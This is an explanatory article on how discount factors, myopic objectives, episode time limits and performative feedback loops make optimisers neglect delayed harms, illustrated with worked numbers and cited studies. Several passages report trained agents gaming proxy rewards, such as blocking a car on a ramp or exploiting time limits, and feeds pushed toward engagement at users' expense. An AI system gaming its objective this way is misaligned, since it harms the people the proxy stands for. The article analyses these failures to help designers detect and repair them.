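# How short-horizon and discounted objectives miss delayed harm

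## What it means for an objective to miss a delayed harm

Designers of decision-making software usually choose a quantity as its objective, such as profit, clicks or travel time saved, and the software searches for the behaviour that makes this quantity as large as possible. A delayed harm is a bad effect of a decision that appears only after some time or some number of further decisions. An objective can leave out such a harm, or give it too little weight to affect the choice, and the software will then routinely pick the harmful option.

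If a workshop skips a service that its water pump needs, it saves €100 this week, but ten weeks later the pump seizes and the repair costs €600. A scheduling program that compares options by this week's spending will skip the service, leaving the workshop €500 worse off.

### Rewards over time

The usual vocabulary for such choices comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. The reward is the number that arrives after each action. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation ("always skip the service" is one). The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a decision. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard form for a decision at step t:

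$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, R_{t+1+k}$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the first reward counts in full, the second counts γ times its size and the third γ² times. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the objective is called myopic. Training often runs in episodes, which are bounded stretches of interaction over which the training procedure adds up reward, such as one game, one drone flight, or one simulated year. The horizon is the delay up to which the objective counts consequences. It can be a fixed number of steps, last until the task ends, or be infinite.

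Bista gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage while its battery runs low. A myopic objective keeps the drone hovering over a dense cluster of users because this earns more reward now than flying to the charger, even though hovering soon ends the mission and recharging may give the larger return.

Most objectives are also proxies, measurable quantities that designers optimise in place of what matters. A proxy can be useful without being exact. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective would rank the options. The same test works for delayed harm. Undercounting the repair bill matters only if it makes the objective rank skipping the pump's service above doing it.

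### Three ways for a late harm to drop out

A discounted objective counts a delayed harm but gives it too little weight. With γ = 0.8 per week, a €600 bill ten weeks away counts as 600 × 0.8¹⁰, or about €64, so skipping the service still looks better by €36. The size of this effect depends on the discount rate, which somebody has to choose, and that choice can determine the decision. According to *Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of how biology, economics and machine learning treat delay, the choice of discount rate dominates the decision in climate policy.

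A cut-off removes the harm from the objective altogether. Suppose the program gives every week full weight but trains in five-week episodes. The seizure in week ten then has a weight of zero, even if it costs €6 million. Some training methods reduce this problem by adding an estimate of what would have followed the cut-off, a technique called bootstrapping. A rule that an auditor checks on a single date also misses later harm. A lender can pass a fairness test on today's applicants even if its loans harm them next year.

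In the remaining case, no reward ever records the harm. If the seized pump cost the workshop nothing but leaked oil into a neighbour's well and did €600 of damage there, the workshop would never receive a bill. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has a well-known example without any delay, in which an agent rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. Immediate harms can therefore go unrecorded too, but delay makes this much more common because late effects are hard to measure. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and human well-being, describes how training usually substitutes signals that arrive at every turn, such as engagement, for well-being, which shows itself late and is difficult to observe at scale.

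The table gives the advantage of skipping the service, in euros, under five ways of counting. A positive number means that the program skips.

| How the objective counts | Harm is a €600 repair bill | Harm is €600 of damage to a neighbour's well |
|---|---|---|
| This week only (γ = 0) | +100 | +100 |
| All weeks, γ = 0.8 | +36 | +100 |
| First five weeks, no discount | +100 | +100 |
| All weeks, γ = 0.95 | −259 | +100 |
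| All weeks, no discount | −500 | +100 |

Lengthening the horizon, whether by raising γ or by moving the last counted week later, makes the program avoid the repair bill it previously ignored. It does not protect the well, because the damage enters every reward as zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any power of γ.

Recommender platforms have already lengthened the horizon of their objectives without measuring users' well-being. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, describe how platforms first optimised for clicks, views and likes, found that these metrics diverged from users' longer-term interests, and moved to measures of "long-term value". Those measures mostly track retention and sustained engagement. A person who comes back every day for a year out of compulsion adds as much to retention as one who comes back gladly. Denton and colleagues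 report that such metrics often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships, or make them worse.

Even when the reward records a harm, looking further ahead does not steadily improve the choice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small decision problem in which the best policy takes the left branch for very small and very large discount factors and the right branch for values in between. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), on energy system planning, compares two options whose costs rise together, one steadily and the other swinging above and below it. With a discount rate of zero, the preferred option keeps changing with the chosen end year, however late it is set. At 3% a year, the preference settles once the horizon reaches about 17 years. The fix in the table works because there is only one harm, at a known date, with nothing significant after it.

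Harms that are not recorded in any reward can also get worse as the optimiser gets better at maximising reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved this for a model in which people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy counts only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an uncounted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute and score higher, so the optimisation could not yet have converged.

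Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, but the proxy counts only revenue and quality. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total is 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to about 14, when revenue and quality reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero. Anyone who checked halfway would have found that both of the company's measures had improved, and so had the true total. The result depends on the attributes competing for resources, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the loss of an uncounted attribute that doesn't.

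Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards into three kinds that roughly match these routes. A misweighted reward counts the right things in the wrong proportions, as discounting does. A reward with the wrong scope measures over a restricted domain, and they list time as one such domain. An ontological error uses different quantities to stand for the same concept, and they class a simulated pandemic policy that ignores political cost as this kind of error. However, their test of wrong scope restricted space rather than time, using a reward that monitored traffic speed only near a highway merge. The test shows that restricting what gets measured can mislead an optimiser, but it doesn't show how often a restriction in time does so.

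### A harm that the optimiser foresees

An objective can miss a delayed harm even when the forecast is correct. The €36 advantage in the table assumes that the pump is certain to seize in week ten, at a cost of €600. The program can still skip the service because the discounted cost of the seizure is €64, while the service costs €100.

A more accurate forecast can even make the choice worse. Suppose the program wrongly predicted that the pump would seize in week three. The discounted bill would then be €600 × 0.8³, or about €307, and the program would service the pump. With the forecast corrected, the program would no longer service the pump, and the workshop would lose the protection the error had given it.

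*Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (2025) describes a related game in which people decide whether to eat a food that damages their health later. Without discounting, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing) in which people avoid the food as long as the time ahead of them is not finite. Discounting the payoffs removes this equilibrium, even though it changes nothing else about the game, including what the players know about the food.

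Experiments with trained agents point the same way, although they vary skill rather than foresight directly. Pan and colleagues trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty rewards and also scored them on the true objective. In one traffic simulation, the aim was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic behind somewhat. Larger models parked the car on the ramp for good, which kept the highway moving but left the passengers stuck. Across the nine rewards, true performance dropped in five cases, and in four of those the drop came with a sudden change of behaviour as models grew. The other four rewards caused no such drop, so a faulty proxy does not always cause harm. Where it did, the more capable agents often did worse on the true objective. Bista describes the outcome as behaviour that is "optimal for the formula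 but undesirable in the real system".

A team facing a delayed harm should therefore find out whether its system failed to predict the harm, or predicted it but had an objective that gave it little or no weight. More data and a better model help when the prediction failed, but not when the objective values the harm at €64 or at zero.

### When decisions change the people they are about

The pump is a simple example because the workshop's choice affects only one machine. Many systems make decisions about people, and those decisions change the people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that estimates a high risk of default for an applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate. The rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. Hardt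 and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that this influence can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. A video that a platform predicts people will like gets a prominent place and more clicks, while a road that a navigation service predicts will be empty fills up with drivers.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that this happens whenever a prediction concerns people. That seems too strong. Economists in the 1950s already distinguished public predictions from private ones, and a private forecast changes nobody's behaviour unless someone acts on it.

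Ordinary machine learning fits a model to a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk, the average prediction error ℓ on the population that the model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

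In practice, companies deploy a model, collect new data and train the next model on it. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the people or data it next learns from. Under certain conditions on the loss and the population's response, retraining converges to a model that is optimal for the population it produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. This stability should not be reassuring because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the data at a stable point do not refute the model, much as in an echo chamber.

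A toy case from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added and the outcome interpreted as loan repayment, shows how an objective can miss a harm. Before any model exists, one group repays 70% of the time and another 30%. A prediction below 50% lowers a group's repayment rate from that starting point, and a prediction above 50% raises it, by a tenth of the prediction's distance from 50%. A model fitted to the original data predicts 30% for the weaker group, whose repayment rate falls to 28% after deployment. Retraining settles at about 27.8%, where prediction and outcome agree. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 25%, and repayment falls to 27.5%. Its risk is lowest because outcomes further from even odds are easier to predict. The stronger group's repayment rate rises by the same amount. The loss measures prediction errors, not missed repayments, so the weaker group's decline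 slightly lowers the loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering the loss "steering", in contrast to "learning".

The basic framework has one limitation that matters a great deal for delayed harm: it has no memory. The population responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note in their survey. People who lost their savings under last year's model would start this year afresh. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, removed this restriction by letting the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. Writing d for the population and T for its response,

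$$d_{t+1} = T(d_t, \theta_t)$$

so that the population after ten rounds depends on all ten models. Kehrenberg and colleagues count the delayed effects of fair lending rules among the problems that performative prediction covers.

When the population has memory, the problem fits the reinforcement learning set-up above. The population is the situation, the choice of model is the action, and each round yields a reward. A bank that judges each year's model by that year's defaults is therefore using a myopic objective, even though each year's damage carries over into the next.

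## How a discount factor shrinks later harm

The bank's myopic objective amounts to γ = 0, whereas most reinforcement learning systems use a value close to 1. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) describes 0.99 as a common choice for simulated robots. At 0.99, a reward keeps 99% of its weight from one step to the next, so a reward of 1 that arrives a thousand steps later counts for about 0.00004.

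### The break-even rule

Suppose an action brings a gain g at once and a harm h after d steps, and changes nothing else. The discounted return then changes by g − γ^d h, so a program that maximises this return takes the action whenever

$$g > \gamma^d h, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d > \frac{\ln(h/g)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

Suppose an action produces a gain of 1 now and a harm of 100 later. At γ = 0.99, the discounted harm is smaller than the gain if the delay exceeds ln(100) / −ln(0.99) = 4.605 / 0.01005, or about 458 steps, so the harmful action is optimal. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is about 4,603 steps.

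The delay beyond which a gain now outweighs a later harm grows only with the logarithm of the harm's size. With a gain of 1 and γ = 0.99, raising the harm from 100 to a million moves this limit from 458 steps to about 1,375. Making the harm permanent doesn't extend the limit much either. A loss of 1 at every step for ever, starting at step d, has a discounted weight of γ^d / (1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is the same as that of a single harm of 100 at step d. So the program will accept one unit of gain today in exchange for losing one unit at every step from about step 458 onwards.

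The duration of 458 steps depends on the system. If a step is a minute, they take under eight hours, and if a step is a day, about fifteen months. The same γ can therefore hide very different harms, and an auditor can learn little from it without knowing the length of a step. An engineer who copies 0.99 from a system that decides daily into one that decides every minute shortens the 458-step limit from about fifteen months to under eight hours. Keeping it at fifteen months would require a γ of about 0.999993, the 1,440th root of 0.99.

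The same arithmetic gives the effective horizon, the delay within which nearly all of a discounted objective's weight lies. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the share that lies at delay d or later is γ^d. The delay at which only a share ε remains is therefore

$$H_\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With ε at 1%, the horizon is again 458 steps for γ = 0.99, but researchers define it in different ways. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, puts it where half the weight remains, which gives 69 steps. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, use 1/(1 − γ), which gives 100 steps and leaves about 37% of the weight outside. Harm beyond any of these horizons still carries some weight. A harm of 100 that arrives after 200 steps, twice Tessler and Mannor's horizon, counts as 13 and outweighs a gain of 1.

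### Why designers discount

One reason to discount rewards is to keep their sum finite. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total return, so we cannot rank them by total return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, their returns are 100 and 200.

Another reason concerns how programs learn values. The value of a situation is the return that the program can expect from there on. Many methods start with rough estimates and improve them with the Bellman update, which replaces each estimate with the best available immediate reward plus discounted next estimate:

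$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

Here s′ is the next situation. If the estimates are off by at most e, one full round of updates leaves them off by at most γe. Discounting therefore guarantees convergence, but convergence slows as γ rises. Cutting the worst error a hundredfold may take 458 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the guarantee disappears. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that training can then diverge, particularly where situations can recur in a loop.

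Discounting also reduces noise in the return. If rewards are independent and each has variance σ², the return over 2,000 steps has variance 2,000σ² without discounting and about 50σ² at γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues measured the effect on simulated robots by running a fixed policy 20 times from the same starting point. The variance of the return grew drastically with the length of the run without discounting, but stayed fairly low at γ = 0.99.

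These reasons for discounting are computational, and none of them implies that a late harm matters less. Discounting can also express that judgement, as it does when an economist chooses a rate for climate policy. Tessler and Mannor describe how machine learning researchers came to mix up the two uses. Researchers traditionally treated γ as part of the problem, but they began to tune it as deep learning methods proved unstable at long horizons. Tuning γ changes the problem that the program solves.

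One way to tell whether a team uses γ as a training tool or as a statement of what it values is to check which total it reports. If the team trains at γ = 0.99 but reports the undiscounted total, γ was a tool, and every late harm that the break-even rule lets through is an error by the team's own standard. If the team does value next year's loss at a fraction of today's, the program has done what the team asked, and anyone who objects has to dispute the discount rate.

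If an activity has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, its expected undiscounted return equals the discounted return at γ = 0.99. A late harm then counts for less because it is less likely to happen. This justifies discounting only for harms that stop with the activity, which excludes harms like oil in a neighbour's well that remains after the workshop closes.

### A loop that loses for ever

Yin and colleagues use an example with three states to illustrate how far the discounted optimum can be from the best total reward. In state s₁, the program receives a reward of −1 whether it stays or moves to s₂. In s₂, it can return to s₁ for a reward of +γ or enter s₃, where the task ends, for a reward of −1.

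| Policy, starting in s₁ | Discounted return | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in s₁ | −1/(1 − γ) | falls without bound |
| Loop between s₁ and s₂ | −1 | falls without bound |
| Leave through s₂ | −1 − γ | −2 |

Each round of the loop costs 1 and then brings back γ. Because the γ arrives one step later, it counts as γ², and the discounted sum over all rounds is (−1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²), which is −1 whatever γ is. The loop beats leaving at every γ between 0 and 1. Meanwhile the undiscounted total falls by 1 − γ in each round. At γ = 0.99 this is a cent on the euro, and it takes 200 rounds before the loop has cost as much as leaving would have. (The introduction to the paper names the leaving policy as the discounted optimum at one point, but the table of returns and the arithmetic both give the loop.)

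Yin and colleagues conclude that moving γ closer to 1 may not help in problems with loops. Their example supports a weaker conclusion, because one of its rewards is γ itself, so raising γ also raises the reward for staying in the loop. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, the program stays in the loop only while γ² + γ < 1.9, or up to about γ = 0.966. If it is fixed at 0.99, the program stays up to about γ = 0.997. Some γ is therefore high enough for each fixed version of the problem, but no single γ is high enough for every version. Hutter makes the same point with games, noting that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess.

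The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in 1962. In a fixed problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor between a critical value and 1, and this policy also has the best long-run average reward. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. Tessler and Mannor state that in tasks that end, every policy that is optimal for the discounted return above the critical value is also optimal for the total reward. In their small grid world, the program receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a wall, except in a puddle on the way, where the reward is −0.5. The critical value is about 0.7. With a lower γ, the program stays in the puddle and ends with a total of −11, whereas walking to the wall would have given −6.5.

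Blackwell's result guarantees that a good enough γ exists, but not that a designer can find it. Rearranging the break-even rule shows that γ must exceed (g/h)^(1/d) for a harm h at delay d to outweigh a gain g. For a gain of 1 and a harm of 100 that comes 10,000 steps later, this minimum is about 0.9995. But the calculation requires the harm's size and delay, and a designer who already knew these for every harm would have little need for the program to discover them.

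A designer also can't simply raise γ until the results stop improving, as a two-branch fork in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* shows. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so the program chooses it only when γ is between 0.28 and 0.72. Without discounting, the left branch is worth 10 and the right branch is worth 0. A team that raised γ from 0.2 to 0.6 would make the program switch to the worse branch, because the longer horizon gives enough weight to the gain of 50 but still too little to the loss that follows.

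### The size of the gap, and two repairs

Yin and colleagues also prove a bound on how much total return a program can lose by training on the discounted objective:

$$\|V^{\pi^+}-V^{\pi_f}\|_{1,\mu} \;\le\; 2L\sqrt{\xi(1-\gamma)M}\;\mathcal{L}^{1/4} + 2L\sqrt{\xi\,\mathcal{L}} + 2L\sqrt{\xi}\,(1-\gamma)M$$

The left side is the average shortfall of the learned policy π_f against π⁺, the policy with the best total. On the right, L is the length of the longest possible episode, M is a ceiling on the value estimates, and ξ is larger when the training data cover the reachable situations poorly. 𝓛 is the discounted Bellman loss, the average squared mismatch between the estimates and their own Bellman updates. Training reduces 𝓛, and the first two terms vanish if 𝓛 reaches zero. The third term remains because it depends on γ and episode length, not on how well training went.

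The bound is loose. For episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, the last term alone is 20M, twenty times the largest value the estimates can take. The bound shows that perfect training on the discounted objective guarantees nothing about the total, but it gives little idea of how much a real system loses. In problems with endless loops, L is infinite and the bound no longer limits anything. Raising γ may still help, and in a fixed finite problem Blackwell's result provides the missing guarantee.

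Yin and colleagues' first repair changes the terminal value, the number that the training procedure assigns to the end of the task, usually zero. In the three-state example they set it to 2/γ. Leaving from s₁ then has a discounted return of −1 + γ, which is higher than the loop's −1, and the undiscounted totals don't change. They recommend lowering the terminal value when all rewards are positive, so that the program stays away from the end, and raising it when all rewards are negative. They also derive how far it must move. In a test problem with ten states, rewards between 0.1 and 20, and γ = 0.99, the terminal value had to be below −2,000.

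A wrong terminal value can do more damage than discounting did. In CartPole, a standard test in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted return above 100 at γ = 0.99. Yin and colleagues set the terminal value to 100.1, so that dropping the pole was worth more than balancing it forever. One of the two algorithms they trained then ended its episodes within ten steps, whereas with a terminal value of zero it balanced the pole for the full 500 steps. To use this method, a designer must therefore already know whether the end of the task is something to seek or to avoid.

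The second repair, reward calibration, works on recorded runs. It computes the total and the discounted return of each run, then reassigns the discounted returns so that a run with a higher total always gets a higher discounted return. It also widens the differences between good runs where discounting had narrowed them. It then spreads the correction evenly over the rewards in each run, and the program trains on the altered data. At γ = 0.97, calibration improved results in all the simulated control tasks tested, and in two lunar landing tasks it matched training at γ = 0.99. On walking tasks of up to 8,000 steps, calibrated training at γ = 0.99 finished with better results than ordinary training at γ = 0.999.

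Calibration uses the ranking of whole runs, so late losses count even if nobody knows in advance when they will occur. The loss must still appear in the recorded total, which excludes anything that happens after recording stops. Tessler and Mannor train a substitute reward on a similar principle. They note that a substitute that may vary with time can restore the correct ranking of runs for any γ above zero, because dividing each reward by γ^t cancels the discount, but that it can't do so at γ = 0. A myopic objective gives two runs with the same first step the same score, even if one ends well and the other badly, whatever reward the designer assigns to that step.

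### Averages over an endless future

Another way to avoid choosing a discount factor is to maximise the long-run average reward,

$$U = \lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{m}$$

Suppose a business can raise its income today but will lose €1 a day forever, starting on day 10,000. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day, the entire loss is worth far less than a cent today. An average-reward objective gives all dates equal weight. The loss lowers the long-run average by the full €1 a day, so the trade scores worse under this objective unless the extra income also lasts.

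The average ignores one-off losses. If the business loses €1 million once, on day 1,000, the loss divided by m goes to zero as m grows, so the average does not change. Even discounting with γ = 0.99 counts that loss as about €43. This is a serious defect for delayed harm, since many of the worst harms happen once. A one-off harm affects the average only if it also lowers later rewards. Hutter mentions losing an arm as an example of something irreversible. If the program needed the arm for its work, losing it would lower every later reward and so the average. A death or a spill that did not affect the program's later income would leave the average unchanged.

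Hutter shows that this indifference to timing can leave a program with no reward, even when no harm is involved. Suppose a program can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward at step k is (k − 1)/k. The reward grows slightly with each step. With a known last step m, the best plan is to wait until m. As m goes to infinity, the best plan becomes waiting forever, and the program gets nothing.

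Blackwell optimality is stricter than having the best average reward. By the break-even rule, a one-off harm larger than the gain that came with it outweighs that gain once γ is close enough to 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore avoids such harms when doing so leaves the average reward unchanged.

Hutter also considers discounts whose horizon grows. If step k, counted from the start of the program's life, has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at step k half of the remaining weight falls within the next k steps. Hutter compares this with people, who at age k seldom plan for more than the next k years. For a gain of 1 and a harm of 100, the break-even delay is then roughly nine times the program's age. After 1,000 steps, the harm outweighs the gain if it is up to about 9,000 steps away. On the first step, though, the gain outweighs a harm only 13 steps away, so the short-sighted decisions come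 at the beginning, when the program has had the least testing.

### When a lower discount factor gives better results

Although the argument so far favours a high γ, experiments often find that training with a lower γ works better. Li and colleagues built three tasks in which a simulated robot has to reason about the order of its moves over up to 2,000 steps. In the first, the robot visits 15 zones as fast as possible. The second adds a deadline for each zone, and missing one ends the run. In the third, the robot has to turn six zones the same colour. They trained policies with PPO, a standard algorithm, with γ at 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and scored every policy without discounting, which is the objective that γ = 1 represents. Training with a lower γ still gave better final scores on all three tasks.

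Tessler and Mannor trained a one-legged hopping robot on a 1,000-step task and found that total reward was highest with a discount factor near γ = 0.99 and fell on both sides. They attribute the lower reward below 0.99 to short-sightedness and the lower reward above it to unstable training, and they describe the discount factor as a filter that removes noise. An estimate of what happens 900 steps ahead may be so noisy that a program does better to ignore it. In statistical terms, the discount factor acts as a regulariser, a restriction that makes a model fit the random variation in its data less closely.

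This is good evidence about those learning algorithms. It is weaker evidence about delayed harm, because Li and colleagues went on to separate the noise from the objective. They changed PPO so that it estimates the variance of the return as well as its average, and makes smaller corrections where the variance is high. With this change, undiscounted training matched or beat ordinary training at γ = 0.99. They also tried a two-level method in which an upper level, trained without discounting, picks the next zone and a lower level steers towards it. On the task with deadlines, the average scores were:

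| Training method | Scored at γ = 0.99 | Scored without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, γ = 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| PPO with variance estimates, γ = 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Two-level method, upper level at γ = 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

Of the three methods, standard PPO scored best on the discounted objective it was trained on and worst on the undiscounted objective, which was the real goal. On one map, two zones were about to expire. The robots trained at γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of them soon failed, while those trained without discounting went straight to the expiring zones. On the other two tasks, the first two methods scored almost the same without discounting, so a discount of this size does not always hurt performance. It hurt most on the task where neglecting a zone could end the run.

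Newer work on robot control suggests that long horizons can also harm learning for reasons largely unrelated to noisy returns. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies to reach goals and varied how far away the training goals were. At test time, a planner gave every policy only nearby goals, so all of them faced the same difficulty. Policies that had learned from distant goals still did worse, much worse if trained by imitation and somewhat worse if trained by reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a distant goal gives little information about the next move. For example, a robot may be able to arrange three objects in up to six different orders and end with the same final picture, which doesn't show which object to pick up first. In some of these experiments, γ sets how distant the training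 goals are and not how much later rewards count, so the result bears on discounting only indirectly.

A designer who lowers γ because training is unstable should still score the result without discounting, over a period long enough to contain the harm. If that score improves, lowering γ helped. A team that evaluates at the training γ will not find out whether it helped, because that evaluation would have ranked standard PPO first in the table above.

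### Several discount factors at once

If no single γ suits every task, a program can learn with several. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* trains ten sets of value estimates in parallel, nine with effective horizons that double from 2 to 512 steps and one without discounting. A small network then learns how much weight to give each set in each situation. The researchers tested this on a sequence of three tasks in small grid worlds. When they ran each discount factor alone, horizons of 16 and 32 steps did best at collecting scattered items, anything from 32 to 512 steps worked for reaching a distant goal, and 128 steps did best in a task with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit.

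The combined program adapted to each task, performed nearly as well as the best single horizon, and learned to reach the vanishing prize in all ten training runs. But on the last task, about half of the runs gave most weight to discount factors that do worse when used alone. The network also learns its weights by reducing average prediction error, and a rare harm adds little to that average. The experiments don't test whether the method would pick a long horizon to avoid such a harm. Separate estimates might still help an auditor, who could look more closely at decisions where they disagree. On the fork with the delayed −50, for example, the estimate at γ = 0.5 is 2.5 higher for the right branch, while the undiscounted estimate is 10 higher for the left.

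Mixing discount factors has a cost that does not depend on learning at all. A fixed mixture no longer shrinks rewards by the same proportion at each step, and Hutter notes that discounts of this kind, applied afresh at every step, produce plans that the program later abandons. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how bad this can get when an agent adds up two goals that have different discount factors. The example is called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day the agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 under γ = 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 under γ = 0.9. The values of four plans are:

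| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. The agent faces the same four plans with the same values tomorrow, so it plays again. It never works and ends up following the worst plan in the table, though it never chose that plan. The pump from the earlier example could fail in this way. If a scheduler discounts savings quickly and safety slowly, it may put off the service every week while always planning it for the week after, so anyone who inspected the plan would find the harm addressed.

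Pitis proves more generally that if goals may have different discount factors, no combined objective whose rewards depend only on the present situation and action can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these is that today's preference about tomorrow's action should still hold tomorrow. The problem disappears if the discount factors are equal. Otherwise the reward must also depend on the past, so that, for example, a second day of play earns less than the first. Pitis proposes a scheme that does this with one extra parameter for each goal. In the pump example, the scheduler would keep a record of how often it has already postponed the service.

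## How the end of an episode cuts harm off

The end of an episode can remove a late harm from the objective, depending on why the episode ended and how the training procedure treats the last step.

An episode terminates when nothing more can happen in the task, as at checkmate. The training procedure truncates an episode when it stops the run at a time limit before the task is over. Designers set such limits because a program usually learns more from many short runs with different starting points than from one long run.

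### Two learning targets

After every step, many learning methods move their value estimate for the current situation towards a target y, which depends on the reward r just received and the next situation s′:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after termination} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{after truncation, and after every ordinary step} \end{cases}$$

After termination no reward can follow, so r alone is correct. After truncation, the procedure should bootstrap, which here means adding γV(s′).

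Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-state task that shows what the wrong target does. The program starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and costs 1 at every step. The run stops after a fixed number of steps. At γ = 0.9, being stuck in B for ever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the targets on the last step are:

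| Action on the last step | Time limit treated as a true ending | Time limit treated as truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Jump to B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 |

If the procedure treats the time limit as a true ending, the best policy is to wait in A and jump at the last moment, because the trap then appears to carry no penalty. The reward function is the same in both columns, so a designer who checked only the rewards would find nothing wrong.

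The program can time the jump only if its input includes a clock showing how many steps remain. Without one, its best policy is to stay in A, except in the shortest episodes. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding a clock when the task really ends at the limit, and their experiments show why designers should not add one to other tasks. A simulated one-legged robot with a clock and a 300-step limit learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

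Training can miss a harm even when the episode really ends and the targets are correct. In another of their tasks, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the run. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. With one place to go and two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if needed succeeds 90% of the time, while overtaking at once succeeds 88% of the time, so the program waits. On the last step it overtakes, because a collision and a late arrival both score zero. If the deadline is real, bootstrapping does not help, and the designer has to add a collision penalty to the reward.

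### Experiments with time limits

Pardo and colleagues tested the two targets on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move earned a reward of −1, staying put earned 0, and a run ended at a goal or after three steps. They trained three programs from random starting cells at γ = 0.99. The first had no clock and treated the three-step limit as a true ending, and it learned to head for the nearest goal even when it could not get there in time. The second had a clock, and it learned to go to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and to stay put otherwise. The third bootstrapped at the limit and learned to head for the goal worth 50, even from cells too far away to reach it in three steps.

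The first program's mistake resembles heavy discounting. Away from the goals, about a third of its moves were the last of their run, and the program counted no future value after them. Each extra move from a goal therefore multiplied the goal's value by about 0.66 instead of 0.99. By this arithmetic, a goal worth 50 that is five moves away counts as about 7, less than an adjacent goal worth 20. With bootstrapping, it counts as about 43. A late loss would shrink in the same way, and an engineer who saw γ = 0.99 in the settings would have no reason to suspect it.

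Treating a time limit as a true ending matters less when runs are long and γ is modest. If one step in a thousand is the last, a γ of 0.99 behaves like 0.989, and its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), falls only from 100 steps to 91. At γ = 0.9999, it falls from 10,000 steps to about 900. A team that raises γ to catch later harms therefore gains little if it still treats a 1,000-step limit as a true ending.

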